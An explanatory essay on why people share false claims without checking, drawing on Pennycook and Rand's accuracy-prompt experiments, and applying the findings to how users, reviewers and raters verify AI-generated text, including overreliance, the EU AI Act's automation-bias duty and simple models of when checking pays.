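# Why people pass along unchecked claims, and what that means for human verification of AI outputs

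## Sharing without checking, and checking what an AI wrote

People often pass on claims without checking them. Psychologists have studied this mainly on social media, by showing people true and false news headlines and asking which they would share. AI writing assistants are now in ordinary office use, which raises a similar question about whether the people who use or approve their text notice when it is wrong. Most of these assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate fluent prose. They sometimes state invented facts, known as hallucinations, in the same confident tone as true ones.

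In the first experiment of *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, participants were willing to share false headlines about the virus that they apparently could have recognized as false if asked. Someone scrolling through a feed might similarly reshare a headline claiming that a household remedy cures COVID-19, even though he would have said it was probably untrue if a friend had asked him.

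Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to condense a sixty-page market report into one page. The summary is well organised, but it includes a claim that sales in the sector fell by 14 per cent, a figure that appears nowhere in the report. She forwards the page to her manager, who puts the number into a presentation. Similar errors have publicly embarrassed large firms. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government in which the consultancy cited several non-existent studies under the names of real researchers. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*, covered an investigation that found a KPMG paper full of hallucinations. A reader of the finished document can tell that checking failed, but not whether nobody looked at the references or somebody looked and found them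 convincing.

The man and the employee each passed on a false claim with a click, without checking it against anything or meaning to deceive. But the man did not write the headline, nobody will take it for his work, and no one appointed him to vet the news. The employee had an AI write her summary and sent it under her own name, so her manager is entitled to assume that she stands behind it.

They also needed different evidence. The man already knew enough about medicine to find the remedy implausible if he had thought about it for a moment. The employee would have had to open the original report, because a fall of 14 per cent is as plausible as a fall of 9 per cent and thought alone would not expose the error. Only the employee needed verification, which means comparing an output with evidence outside it, such as a source, a calculation or a test.

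### Why people share what they could have known was false

One explanation, the confusion account, is that people share false claims because they believe them, which makes false sharing a problem of knowledge. On the preference account, people know the claims are false but share them anyway because they value something else more than accuracy, such as helping their party or provoking the other one.

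The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue for another explanation, the inattention account, which holds that people share false claims mainly because they don't consider accuracy when deciding what to share. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) point to the social media setting, where users scroll fast, often to relax. News is mixed in with family photos and cat videos, for which accuracy is irrelevant, and every post shows how many likes it has. People in that setting can share falsehoods even though they don't want to. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* states the account's two premises, that people think it is important to share only accurate information and that they can tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones fairly well when asked.

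All three accounts can be true of different people, or of one person on different days. MIT News' *A remedy for the spread of false news?* describes an experiment in which Rand and colleagues attributed about half of false sharing to inattention, more than to either of the other two causes. The proportions matter because the remedies differ. Confused people need better information, people who knowingly share falsehoods need a reason to stop, and inattentive people may need only a reminder.

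An accuracy prompt is a short message or task that makes people think about accuracy without saying which claims are false. Typically, a researcher asks participants to judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate before showing them the headlines of interest. Pennycook and Rand stress two practical advantages: a prompt takes seconds, and the sender does not need to know in advance which stories are false. The second advantage would carry over to AI outputs, since an employer could send reminders without knowing which summaries contained invented figures.

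Researchers can't tell whether a prompt works just by counting false shares, because people can lower that count by sharing less of everything. They usually measure sharing discernment, which is the percentage of true items a person would share minus the percentage of false items. Someone who would share six of ten true headlines and four of ten false ones has a discernment of 20 percentage points. If the same person later shares three of the true headlines and one of the false ones, they share far fewer false headlines, but their discernment is still 20 points.

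Pennycook and Rand state that prompting people to think about accuracy changes what they share only when they can readily tell, once they consider it, whether a headline is true or false. People can do this with the COVID-19 remedy, but the employee can't do it with the invented sales figure, so the second premise of the inattention account fails for the employee even if the first holds.

Her case also fits the other accounts loosely. She may have read the figure and believed it, which would be confusion. It is less likely that she knew it was false and sent it anyway. But she may also have wondered about the number, estimated that finding it in sixty pages would take twenty minutes, and decided that the assistant was probably right. In that case she considered accuracy, did not know the claim was false, and judged that checking would take too long. None of the three accounts quite describes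 that decision, because they were developed to explain how people share headlines, where the effort of checking is seldom the main obstacle.

### Accepting and rejecting what an AI produced

Research on AI use has its own vocabulary for these failures. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting, or needlessly redoing, an output that is right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about fifty papers, set the two errors beside the two ways of getting it right:

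| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

As with sharing discernment, the two error rates in the table need to be read together, because a person can avoid underreliance by accepting every AI answer or avoid overreliance by rejecting every one. The override rate, the share of consulted AI answers that a person does not adopt, is likewise informative only when researchers report it separately for right and wrong answers.

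Overreliance is an act, which makes it different from trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a person can overrely on an assistant without thinking especially well of it. Their definition is somewhat wider than the one above because it also covers giving a system a task it should not be given.

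Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence, is one possible cause of overreliance. It is much older than chatbots. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had already documented it in aviation. By definition, it requires some contrary evidence. A pilot who obeys an automated warning while the other instruments contradict it shows automation bias. An employee who passes along an AI's figure without checking it is overrelying on the AI, but if she has no conflicting figure in front of her, it is doubtful that she is showing automation bias.

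Her summary also doesn't fit the table well. Most of the page was right and one number was wrong, so neither "accept" nor "reject" describes well what she should have done. Passi and colleagues note that most studies of reliance assume that an output is wholly right or wholly wrong, and that somebody already knows which. Text from a language model often meets neither assumption.

Passi and colleagues also discuss an objection to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose a person gets a certain kind of question right 60 per cent of the time and an AI gets it right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, and it turns out to be the rare wrong one, a strict count of outcomes will include this as overreliance, even though accepting the answer was sensible. For generative AI, they favour a different standard, under which reliance is appropriate whenever the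 AI could be expected to do better than the person. This seems right as a standard for blame. It is less help to whoever receives the wrong answer, and an organisation that wants to know how many errors its staff miss still has to count outcomes. Overreliance measured by outcomes is therefore worth tracking, as long as nobody equates it with carelessness.

### Users, reviewers and raters

"Human verification" of AI outputs can mean several jobs. In the most common one, a user asks a question and decides whether to rely on the answer. No one assigns the user to check the answer, and no one finds out if they don't. When the answer concerns only the user, a mistake mostly harms the user.

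A reviewer is a person assigned to accept, correct or reject an AI output, such as the partner who signs a consultancy's report or the programmer who approves AI-written code before it is added to a product. Other people act on the reviewer's approval, often because they assume it means they don't need to check the output themselves. A reviewer who approves without looking may therefore do more harm than having no reviewer.

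Before a model reaches the public, its developer shows raters outputs, often two answers to the same question, and asks which is better. The developer then trains the model to produce more of what raters prefer. If raters favour a fluent answer containing an invented figure over a duller but correct one, training makes the model slightly more likely to invent figures. A consistent mistake among raters can affect every answer the model later gives, rather than the single decision that a user's mistake spoils.

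One person can be a user, a reviewer and a rater in the same morning. The employee was a user when she asked for the summary. When she forwarded it, her manager probably treated her as a reviewer, whether or not she saw herself as one. If she then clicked a thumbs-up button under the assistant's answer, and the developer trains on such feedback, she was also a rater.

Developers depend on raters, users and reviewers because their models still make mistakes that the developers cannot catch in advance. Raters supply the training signal, and users and reviewers are left to catch the remaining errors, commonly with an on-screen notice that the assistant can be wrong. Passi and colleagues describe human oversight as an established way, in both policy and practice, to limit the harm from generative AI, and warn that overreliance undermines it. Models produce long, polished text in seconds, which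 makes checking it more work, and people tend to take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

Regulators rely on the same people. They cannot inspect each output, so they require organisations to ensure that someone can. Raters matter to regulators indirectly, because raters' judgements shape the models that reach the market.

### The duty to "remain aware"

The European Union has made this dependence explicit in its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current wording, covers "high-risk" systems, which are broadly those that serve as a safety component in a regulated product or that organisations use in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The provider (the company that develops the system) must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These overseers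 must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what it produces. Article 14's term for this tendency is automation bias, though its wording covers nearly all overreliance, whether or not there is evidence against the output.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They doubt that the duty falls on the right party. Article 14 addresses providers, but any automation bias will occur inside the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but the awareness duty does not extend to it. Workload, incentives and office routine also affect how readily people defer to a machine, and a provider controls none of these. Enforcement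 looks difficult too, because showing that an overseer was biased usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI (available on EUR-Lex), that delayed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated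 in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Article 14 will not apply to most office use, even once it is in force. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, and a general-purpose assistant that summarises market reports would not usually be one of them. The employee's firm has only the looser duty in Article 4, which requires organisations to support their staff's "AI literacy" but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

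In one case, Article 14 requires a check as well as awareness. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a database, two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. For other systems, the article doesn't specify what an overseer who remains aware should then do.

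A duty of awareness makes most sense if overseers could recognise a bad output but do not stop to consider whether it is true. This is the inattention account of sharing, applied to oversight. If it holds there, keeping the danger in mind should help, much as an accuracy prompt might have helped the man on the bus. But overseers may already consider whether an output is true and still be unable to tell a real figure from an invented one. Awareness will then change little until someone also gives them the source documents and the time to read them. The evidence therefore needs to show whether people who approve wrong AI outputs fail at the same step as people who share false claims. They may never ask themselves whether the output is true, or they may ask but lack the means or the will to find out.

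## A model of how an error gets passed on

The inattention account also has a mathematical form, which shows what an accuracy prompt should do and where the account stops applying. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes a limited-attention utility model, where utility means how much a person expects to gain from a choice. In this model, sharing a headline can be worth something because the headline suits the sharer's party or is funny, and it is worth less if the headline seems false. But people weigh only the considerations on their minds at that moment.

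For a headline $x$ with $k$ characteristics, the utility of sharing it is

$$U(x) = -a_1\beta_F F(x) + \sum_{i=2}^{k} a_i\beta_i C_i(x)$$

Here $F(x)$ is how false the headline seems to the person, from 0 for entirely true to 1 for entirely false, and $C_2(x)$ to $C_k(x)$ measure its other characteristics, such as partisan fit and humour. The $\beta$s are the person's preferences. $\beta_F$ is how much they dislike sharing falsehoods, and each other $\beta_i$ is how much they value characteristic $i$. The $a$s represent attention, and each is 1 if the person is considering that characteristic and 0 if not. A person can consider only $m$ characteristics at once, so the $a$s add up to $m$. In the simplest version of the model, people share whenever $U(x)$ is above zero, but in a more realistic version the probability of sharing rises smoothly with $U(x)$.

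Standard utility theory sets every $a$ to 1, so people consider everything they care about in every decision. In the limited-attention model, someone can strongly dislike sharing falsehoods and still share one, because $\beta_F$ has no effect when $a_1$ is 0. Pennycook and Rand stress that a prompt is supposed to change the $a$s without changing the $\beta$s.

### What a prompt can change

The supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* works through a case with three characteristics (accuracy, partisan fit and humour), of which a person considers two at a time. Let $p$ be the chance that accuracy is one of the two. When it is, the other is equally likely to be partisan fit or humour. The table gives the utility of a headline that is false, suits the reader's party and is funny, so it scores 1 for falsehood, partisan fit and humour. The three readers in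 the table have invented preferences. The confused reader has the same preferences as the inattentive one but believes the headline, so $F(x)$ is 0.

| What the reader considers | Chance | Inattentive reader ($\beta_F$ = 1, $\beta_P$ = 0.8, $\beta_H$ = 0.3) | Partisan reader ($\beta_F$ = 1, $\beta_P$ = 1.5, $\beta_H$ = 1.2) | Confused reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and partisan fit | $p/2$ | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
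| Accuracy and humour | $p/2$ | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partisan fit and humour | $1-p$ | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| **Probability of sharing** | | $1-p$ | 1 | 1 |

An accuracy prompt raises $p$. If it raises $p$ from 0.4 to 0.5, the inattentive reader's chance of sharing the headline falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The partisan reader still shares it, because the prompt only draws attention to a fault this reader is willing to overlook. The confused reader also still shares it, having thought about accuracy and found nothing wrong. A reader can also be a mixed case. Someone who would put party before accuracy, but not a joke before accuracy, shares with probability $1-p/2$, so the same prompt has half the effect it has on the inattentive reader.

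A successful prompt is therefore evidence of inattention, but when a prompt fails, researchers can't tell whether people were confused or didn't care unless they also ask them whether they believed what they shared. Pennycook and colleagues did this and found a split of 51 per cent inattention, 33 per cent confusion and 16 per cent preference.

The formula explains less well why a prompt would make people share more true news. Accuracy enters it only as a penalty, so thinking about accuracy can't make a true headline more attractive. Yet Capraro and Celadin (2022) found that adding "I think this news is accurate" to the share button reduced sharing of false news and increased sharing of true news. They use the limited-attention model to argue that the button may make people consider their decisions more carefully. One way to represent this in the formula is to raise $m$. A reader who can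 consider only accuracy and humour may pass over a true story that suits their party because it isn't funny. If they also consider party, they share it, and they still reject a false story as long as they care more about accuracy than about party.

Pennycook and colleagues also fitted the model to data from two of their experiments, which used a total of 44 headlines. They estimated that participants who saw no prompt considered accuracy with a probability of 0.40 in one experiment and 0.60 in the other, and that participants valued accuracy at least as much as partisan fit. They assumed that the prompt did not change preferences. If it had made people care more about accuracy, they would have mistaken that change for increased attention. The assumption has some support, because participants who saw the prompt rated sharing only accurate news as no more important than other participants did.

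The data are much better evidence that people often fail to consider accuracy than they are of exactly how often. The researchers tried a variant of the model in which people attend more to whatever they care about more. It fitted the data exactly as well and gave the same preferences, but it put the chance of considering accuracy in the first experiment at 0.07 instead of 0.40. In the second experiment, the chance was 0.61, almost unchanged.

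### From headlines to AI outputs

These experiments asked people whether a claim was accurate "to the best of your knowledge", and looking it up was not part of the task. Until the employee opens the market report, $F(x)$ stays close to 0 for her invented sales figure, and she is in the same position as the confused reader in the table.

A model of AI errors therefore needs a step at which the person gets outside evidence, and that step takes time. One simple version is a chain of four steps. Someone corrects an error only if they consider whether the output is accurate, verify it, detect the error and act on what they found:

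$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{consider}) \times P(\text{verify}) \times P(\text{detect}) \times P(\text{act})$$

Each probability after the first applies only to cases that got through the previous step. The older accounts fit into this chain. Inattention is a failure to consider accuracy, confusion is a failure to detect the error, and someone who knowingly shares a falsehood has detected it but doesn't act. None of these accounts covers a failure to verify. Most headline experiments leave verification out, so they can't show how many people would have skipped it.

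Research on human oversight of AI makes some of the same distinctions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which is noticing that something is wrong, from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop or change the output. Within monitoring, it also separates access to the relevant cues from the ability to recognise them. A reviewer may have the source document open and miss the discrepancy, or find it ten minutes before the deadline and leave it uncorrected. Intervention may also fail to fix the error, as in the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), where a worker who catches an AI error redoes the task and can get it wrong again.

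The time a person spends checking is also a poor guide to how many errors they catch. Huang and colleagues apply their model to a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI's help. By their calculation, the clinician spent most of the time on the assisted cases checking, yet caught only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. That figure is very shaky, because it rests on the clinician getting one more case right than the AI did alone. The example illustrates how a person could spend most of their time checking and still miss most errors, but it doesn't measure how well clinicians check.

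Some invented numbers show how losses build up along the chain. Suppose an assistant produces 100 faulty outputs. Users consider whether 60 of them are accurate, verify 40, find the error in 28 and correct 26, so 74 errors get through. The table compares this case with two improvements, each of which leaves the rates at the other steps unchanged.

| Illustrative figures | Starting point | Accuracy considered for 90 | Detection raised from 70% to 90% |
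|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy considered | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Verified | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Error detected | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| Error corrected | 26 | 39 | about 33 |
| **Error passed on** | **74** | **61** | **about 67** |

Reminding users to consider accuracy helps here, but even if they did so every time, most of the errors, about 57, would still get through. The reminder does better than the improvement in detection only because it is a larger change. It increases how often users consider accuracy by half, whereas going from 70 to 90 per cent increases detection by less than a third. Because the steps multiply, the effect depends on the proportional change at a step, not on where the step comes in the chain.

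The reminder's advantage also rests on the assumption that the people it reaches are as willing to verify as those who would have thought about accuracy anyway. They may be less willing. If users verify the extra 30 outputs at half the usual rate, between 67 and 68 errors get through, and the reminder does no better than the improvement in detection.

Real checking doesn't always follow this order. A reader may recognize an absurd figure as wrong without verifying it. Reviewers may also verify claims they don't doubt, because their employer requires them to open every cited source.

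### When skipping the check is reasonable

Someone who wonders whether an output is right and then doesn't check it may be careless, but they may also have judged correctly that checking wasn't worth it. Checking pays if

$$\text{error probability} \times \text{chance of detection} \times \text{loss} > \text{cost of checking}$$

The rule follows from a model in *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), in which readers decide whether to ignore, verify or trust research papers. The average loss from trusting an output without checking it is the probability of an error times the loss the error would cause. Checking avoids the part of that average loss that comes from errors the check would find, but it takes effort every time, even when nothing is wrong.

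Suppose an uncaught error adds 100 minutes of later work, a check takes 3 minutes, and a check finds 70 per cent of errors. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × 100 = 1.4 minutes on average, which is less than the time it takes. At an error rate of 10 per cent, it saves 7 minutes and is well worth doing. The break-even error rate is about 4.3 per cent.

At the 2 per cent error rate, a firm that checks none of its 1,000 outputs passes on 20 errors and loses 2,000 minutes to them. If it checked everything, it would spend 3,000 minutes on checking and lose another 600 to the six errors it missed. The firm is right not to check, although anyone who later finds the 20 errors will probably think it should have.

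Checks that aren't worth making can be common. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) describes an experiment with 74 invented scenarios in which AI models could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of them. In one scenario, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models paid for it. We can't infer from invented scenarios how often an office worker should skip a check.

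The rule is hard to apply because the user seldom knows the error probability. An employee who believes that her assistant is wrong 2 per cent of the time will skip the check even if the true figure is 10 per cent. An average can also mislead her if most errors are in figures and citations, because she should then check only those. The chance of detecting an error also varies, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

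In Kuhle's model, AI reduces the effort of writing papers while readers have no more attention than before, so checking one paper takes time that another needed. Readers respond by trusting authors with good reputations and ignoring unknown ones, and as the effort of writing falls towards zero, so does the share of papers that anyone verifies. A reviewer with a growing queue of AI drafts has much the same problem. But if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, readers in the model verify more.

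Whether people check also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent and an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes of the firm's time, but the employee who let it through loses only 20 of those minutes. A check saves the firm 7 minutes on average but saves her only 1.4, so the firm wants the check and she has good reason to skip it. Huang and colleagues show that this conflict can arise without any bias or overconfidence on the worker's part. In their model, giving AI to workers who are poor at verifying can leave the employer worse off. A more capable AI can make this happen with more workers, because they hand over tasks they would otherwise have done themselves. The model describes idealised workers, and nobody has shown that offices behave this way. If they do, an accuracy prompt won't help much, because it directs the employee's attention without changing what she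 stands to lose.

### Discernment and general suspicion

The chain follows only faulty outputs, so it cannot show what happens to the correct ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer handles 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and rejects 26 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. After a stern warning about AI errors, the same reviewer rejects 39 wrong outputs and 180 right ones. The reviewer now catches 50% more errors but is no better at telling right from wrong, since the gap between the two rejection rates has shrunk from 21 percentage points to 19. If each uncaught error wastes 100 minutes and redoing a good output takes 20, the warning saves 1,300 minutes but adds 2,700 minutes of unnecessary work.

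Psychologists separate these two changes with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people overseeing AI. Let $H$ be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects and $R$ the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(R), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(R)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer wants before rejecting anything, and a lower value means a greater readiness to reject. In the example, the warning lowers the criterion from about 1.1 to 0.6, but it also lowers sensitivity from about 1.0 to 0.6. The reviewer has become more suspicious and less discerning.

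Accuracy alone can hide such a shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two imaginary forensic analysts who get identical results, although their AI tools have led them to decide in different ways. A count of caught errors can hide even more, because a reviewer can catch almost every error while rejecting nearly everything. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The recommendations came with increasingly detailed accounts of how another AI had supposedly checked them. On average, the reviewing models caught at least 99 per cent of the bad recommendations, however detailed the account. But as the accounts grew longer, the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Two of the five models barely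 changed. The experiment doesn't show how people would react, since all the reviewers were AI models and always had the evidence of each error in front of them.

People can also be too suspicious. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they rejected its advice 80 per cent of the time if the AI was wrong, and 66 per cent of the time if it was right. They disagreed with the AI in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At those rates, people ended up right in about 18 of the 34 cases, but would have been right in about 21 if they had always accepted the AI's advice.

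An accuracy prompt could make a reviewer better at telling true claims from false ones, or it could just make her more suspicious of all of them. If she can't check the source, she can act on her doubts only by rejecting more claims, and she will doubt the real figures as much as the invented one.

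## Survey experiments on why people share false news

The main evidence for the inattention account comes from six survey studies that Pennycook and colleagues ran between 2017 and 2020 and reported in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. All the participants were American, and the headlines they could choose to share were political. Except in study 2, the main results cover only people who said they would consider sharing political content online, because other people's answers are little help in explaining why anyone shares it.

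### Rating a headline and sharing it

In study 1, about 1,000 people saw 36 news stories from social media, each with its headline, picture and opening sentence. Half of the stories were true and half were entirely false. Half of each kind favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Some participants, chosen at random, said whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it.

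| Difference in "yes" answers, in percentage points | True rather than false headlines | Headlines that suit the participant's party rather than the other |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | 55.9 | 10.1 |
| Would you consider sharing it? | 5.9 | 19.3 |

One of the false headlines read "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests". Among Republicans, 15.7 per cent of those who judged its accuracy thought it was accurate, while 51.1 per cent of those who answered the sharing question said they would consider sharing it.

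Because different people answered the two questions, the study can't identify anyone who disbelieved a headline and would have shared it anyway. But the question each person got was random, so both groups should have found about the same headlines believable. Of the false headlines that suited their own party, one group rated 18.2 per cent accurate, and the other would have considered sharing 37.4 per cent. Even if people shared every one they believed, belief would account for only about half of the sharing.

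The confusion account therefore can't fully explain the results, but these numbers fit the preference account quite well. Perhaps Republicans knew that the caravan story was false and liked it anyway. Pennycook and colleagues argue against this by citing what participants said they valued. At the end of study 1, they asked how important it was to share only accurate news. The most common answer was "extremely important", although the average was only about 3.7 on a five-point scale. In study 2, 401 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and region rated accuracy as more important to their sharing than whether a post was surprising, interesting, funny or in line with their politics. This is weak evidence, since it is easy to tell a researcher that you value accuracy, and people who knowingly share falsehoods might well do so.

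### One headline as a reminder

Studies 3 to 5 are a better test of the two remaining accounts, because an accuracy prompt should affect inattentive sharers but not people who share falsehoods knowingly.

The researchers asked some participants to rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to help prepare another study. These participants then rated how likely they would be to share each of 20 or 24 political headlines on Facebook, on a six-point scale. The control group went straight to the political headlines. The cover story was meant to stop participants from connecting the accuracy question with the sharing questions and giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

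The table converts the answers to a scale from 0 ("extremely unlikely") to 100 ("extremely likely"), using regression results from the supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. Discernment here is the average rating for true headlines minus the average for false ones.

| | Participants analysed | Discernment without the prompt | Discernment with the prompt | Change for false headlines | Change for true headlines |
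|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3 | 727 | 5.4 | 10.7 | −5.5 | −0.2 |
| Study 4 | 780 | 4.6 | 11.0 | −5.8 | +0.7 |
| Study 5 | 671 | 1.6 | 7.0 | −8.2 | −2.7 |

The prompt had no statistically significant effect on sharing of true headlines, so it did not simply make people share less of everything. It doubled discernment in study 3 and multiplied it by 2.4 in study 4, but discernment was very low to begin with. In study 3, the gap between true and false headlines grew from about a quarter of a point to about half a point on the original six-point scale. The effect on discernment remained, though slightly weaker, when the researchers included people who never share political content.

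Study 5 had two further groups. One began by rating how funny a headline was and later shared no differently from the control group. This suggests that answering a question about a headline makes people more careful only if the question is about accuracy. The other group began by saying how far they agreed that it is important to share only accurate and unbiased news. This also improved discernment, but by less (3.8 points rather than 5.4), and the drop in sharing false headlines was too small to be statistically reliable.

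Two other patterns fit inattention better than preference. The prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that people in separate pretests had found least plausible, with correlations across headlines of 0.61 to 0.71. In studies 3 and 4, it also improved discernment more for headlines that suited the participant's party than for those that suited the other party. If people were knowingly sharing falsehoods that helped their party, the prompt should have had the least effect on those headlines.

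We can't tell from these experiments how much false sharing is due to inattention. Someone who rates the accuracy of one headline at the start may have forgotten about accuracy by the tenth, so the prompt probably affects only some inattentive people.

### Dividing false shares among three causes

In study 6, the researchers tried to eliminate inattention. One group rated the accuracy of each headline immediately before saying how likely they were to share it. The control group answered only the sharing question. The headlines were the 24 from study 3, and the main analysis covers about 400 people.

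Pennycook and colleagues first turned every answer into a yes or a no. Anything from "slightly likely" upwards counted as sharing, and "somewhat accurate" or "very accurate" counted as belief. Let $F_c$ be the fraction of false headlines that the control group would share and $F_t$ the fraction that the rating group would share. Let $N$ be the number of false headlines that the rating group would share, of which they rated $N_{acc}$ accurate and $N_{inacc}$ inaccurate. Then

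$$f_{\text{inattention}} = \frac{F_c - F_t}{F_c}, \qquad f_{\text{confusion}} = \frac{N_{acc}}{N}\cdot\frac{F_t}{F_c}, \qquad f_{\text{preference}} = \frac{N_{inacc}}{N}\cdot\frac{F_t}{F_c}$$

For every 100 false shares in the control group, the rating group would make about 49, given equal numbers of people and headlines. The researchers attribute the other 51 to inattention, because the only change they made was to have people consider accuracy first. They attribute about 33 of the remaining 49 to confusion, because participants had rated those headlines accurate, and about 16 to preference, because participants had shared them despite rating them inaccurate.

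| Cause | Share of false sharing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 51.2% | 38.4 to 62.0% |
| Confusion | 33.1% | 25.1 to 42.4% |
| Preference | 15.8% | 11.1 to 21.5% |

The intervals are wide. Inattention and confusion both clearly exceed preference, but the 18-point gap between inattention and confusion is not statistically significant. The researchers also thought of this analysis only after running the experiment. They had preregistered (publicly committed in advance to) a simpler test of whether rating headlines improves discernment. However, they had collected the data in two rounds, and each round gave much the same split.

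The more serious doubts concern the method's assumption that rating a headline only restores people's attention to accuracy. A participant who marks a headline "not at all accurate" and then agrees to share it is admitting to spreading a falsehood, so some people who would happily share it on Facebook may say in the survey that they wouldn't. The formula will count them as inattentive when they belong under preference. Studies 3 to 5 used a cover story to guard against this kind of answer, but Study 6 could not, because the two questions appeared side by side.

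Rating headlines may also make people more cautious in general. The formula uses only false headlines, so it would count any general drop in sharing as inattention. In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) ran a similar comparison in which participants rated all 16 headlines either before or after making all their sharing decisions. They reported that rating first reduced sharing overall, presumably by making people more cautious, but mostly reduced sharing of false headlines, from 13 to 9 per cent. Putting these percentages into the formula from study 6 gives an inattention share of about 31 per cent instead of 51. The comparison is rough, because the percentages are estimates from a statistical model and participants may have forgotten some of their ratings before deciding what to share. Still, it suggests that the 51 per cent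 depends a good deal on the study's design.

The 16 per cent also doesn't capture the total contribution of politics. Partisanship can make people believe a false headline, and Pennycook and colleagues list politically motivated reasoning among the possible sources of confusion. It can also contribute to the sharing they attribute to inattention. Forgetting about accuracy explains why people's doubts didn't stop them from sharing, but they still needed some reason to share, and in study 1 whether a headline suited a person's party predicted sharing much better than whether it was true.

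The split also depends on the headlines. The researchers took the false ones from the fact-checking site Snopes, and many were outlandish enough to recognise as false with a moment's thought. If the falsehoods were as plausible as the employee's invented sales figure, rating accuracy would stop fewer shares, and confusion would account for a larger part of the false sharing. A reviewer assigned to judge an AI's work is in much the same position as the rating group, because both are asked to consider accuracy. Participants in that group believed about two-thirds of the false headlines they were still willing to share.

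### What hypothetical sharing leaves out

Participants in these six studies didn't actually share anything, and they had no followers to impress or friends who might think less of them. They had to decide on every headline, whereas people on a real feed scroll past most of what they see. They also couldn't open the stories, so the surveys can't show how many people would have read an article or looked for other evidence before sharing it.

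To defend the method, Pennycook and colleagues cite earlier work in which the headlines people said they would share were also the ones Twitter users shared more often. This supports the surveys' ranking of headlines, but it doesn't establish that half of real false sharing is due to inattention. The same ranking could appear if survey respondents are mostly inattentive and people who share political news on Twitter mostly want to annoy the other party. Partly to address this, the researchers followed their surveys with a trial on Twitter.

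The missing audience probably matters most for political motives. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Marie and Petersen (2025) combined a study of 1,308 Twitter users with two online experiments on about 3,400 people, and found that a key driver of partisan sharing is the belief that one's audience has the same politics. A survey participant has no audience, or at best an imaginary one, so headline surveys may understate how often people share to please their own side. They may also understate inattention, because a quiet questionnaire with one headline at a time is less distracting than a feed. The surveys alone provide no good way to tell which error is larger.

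### Partisan motives

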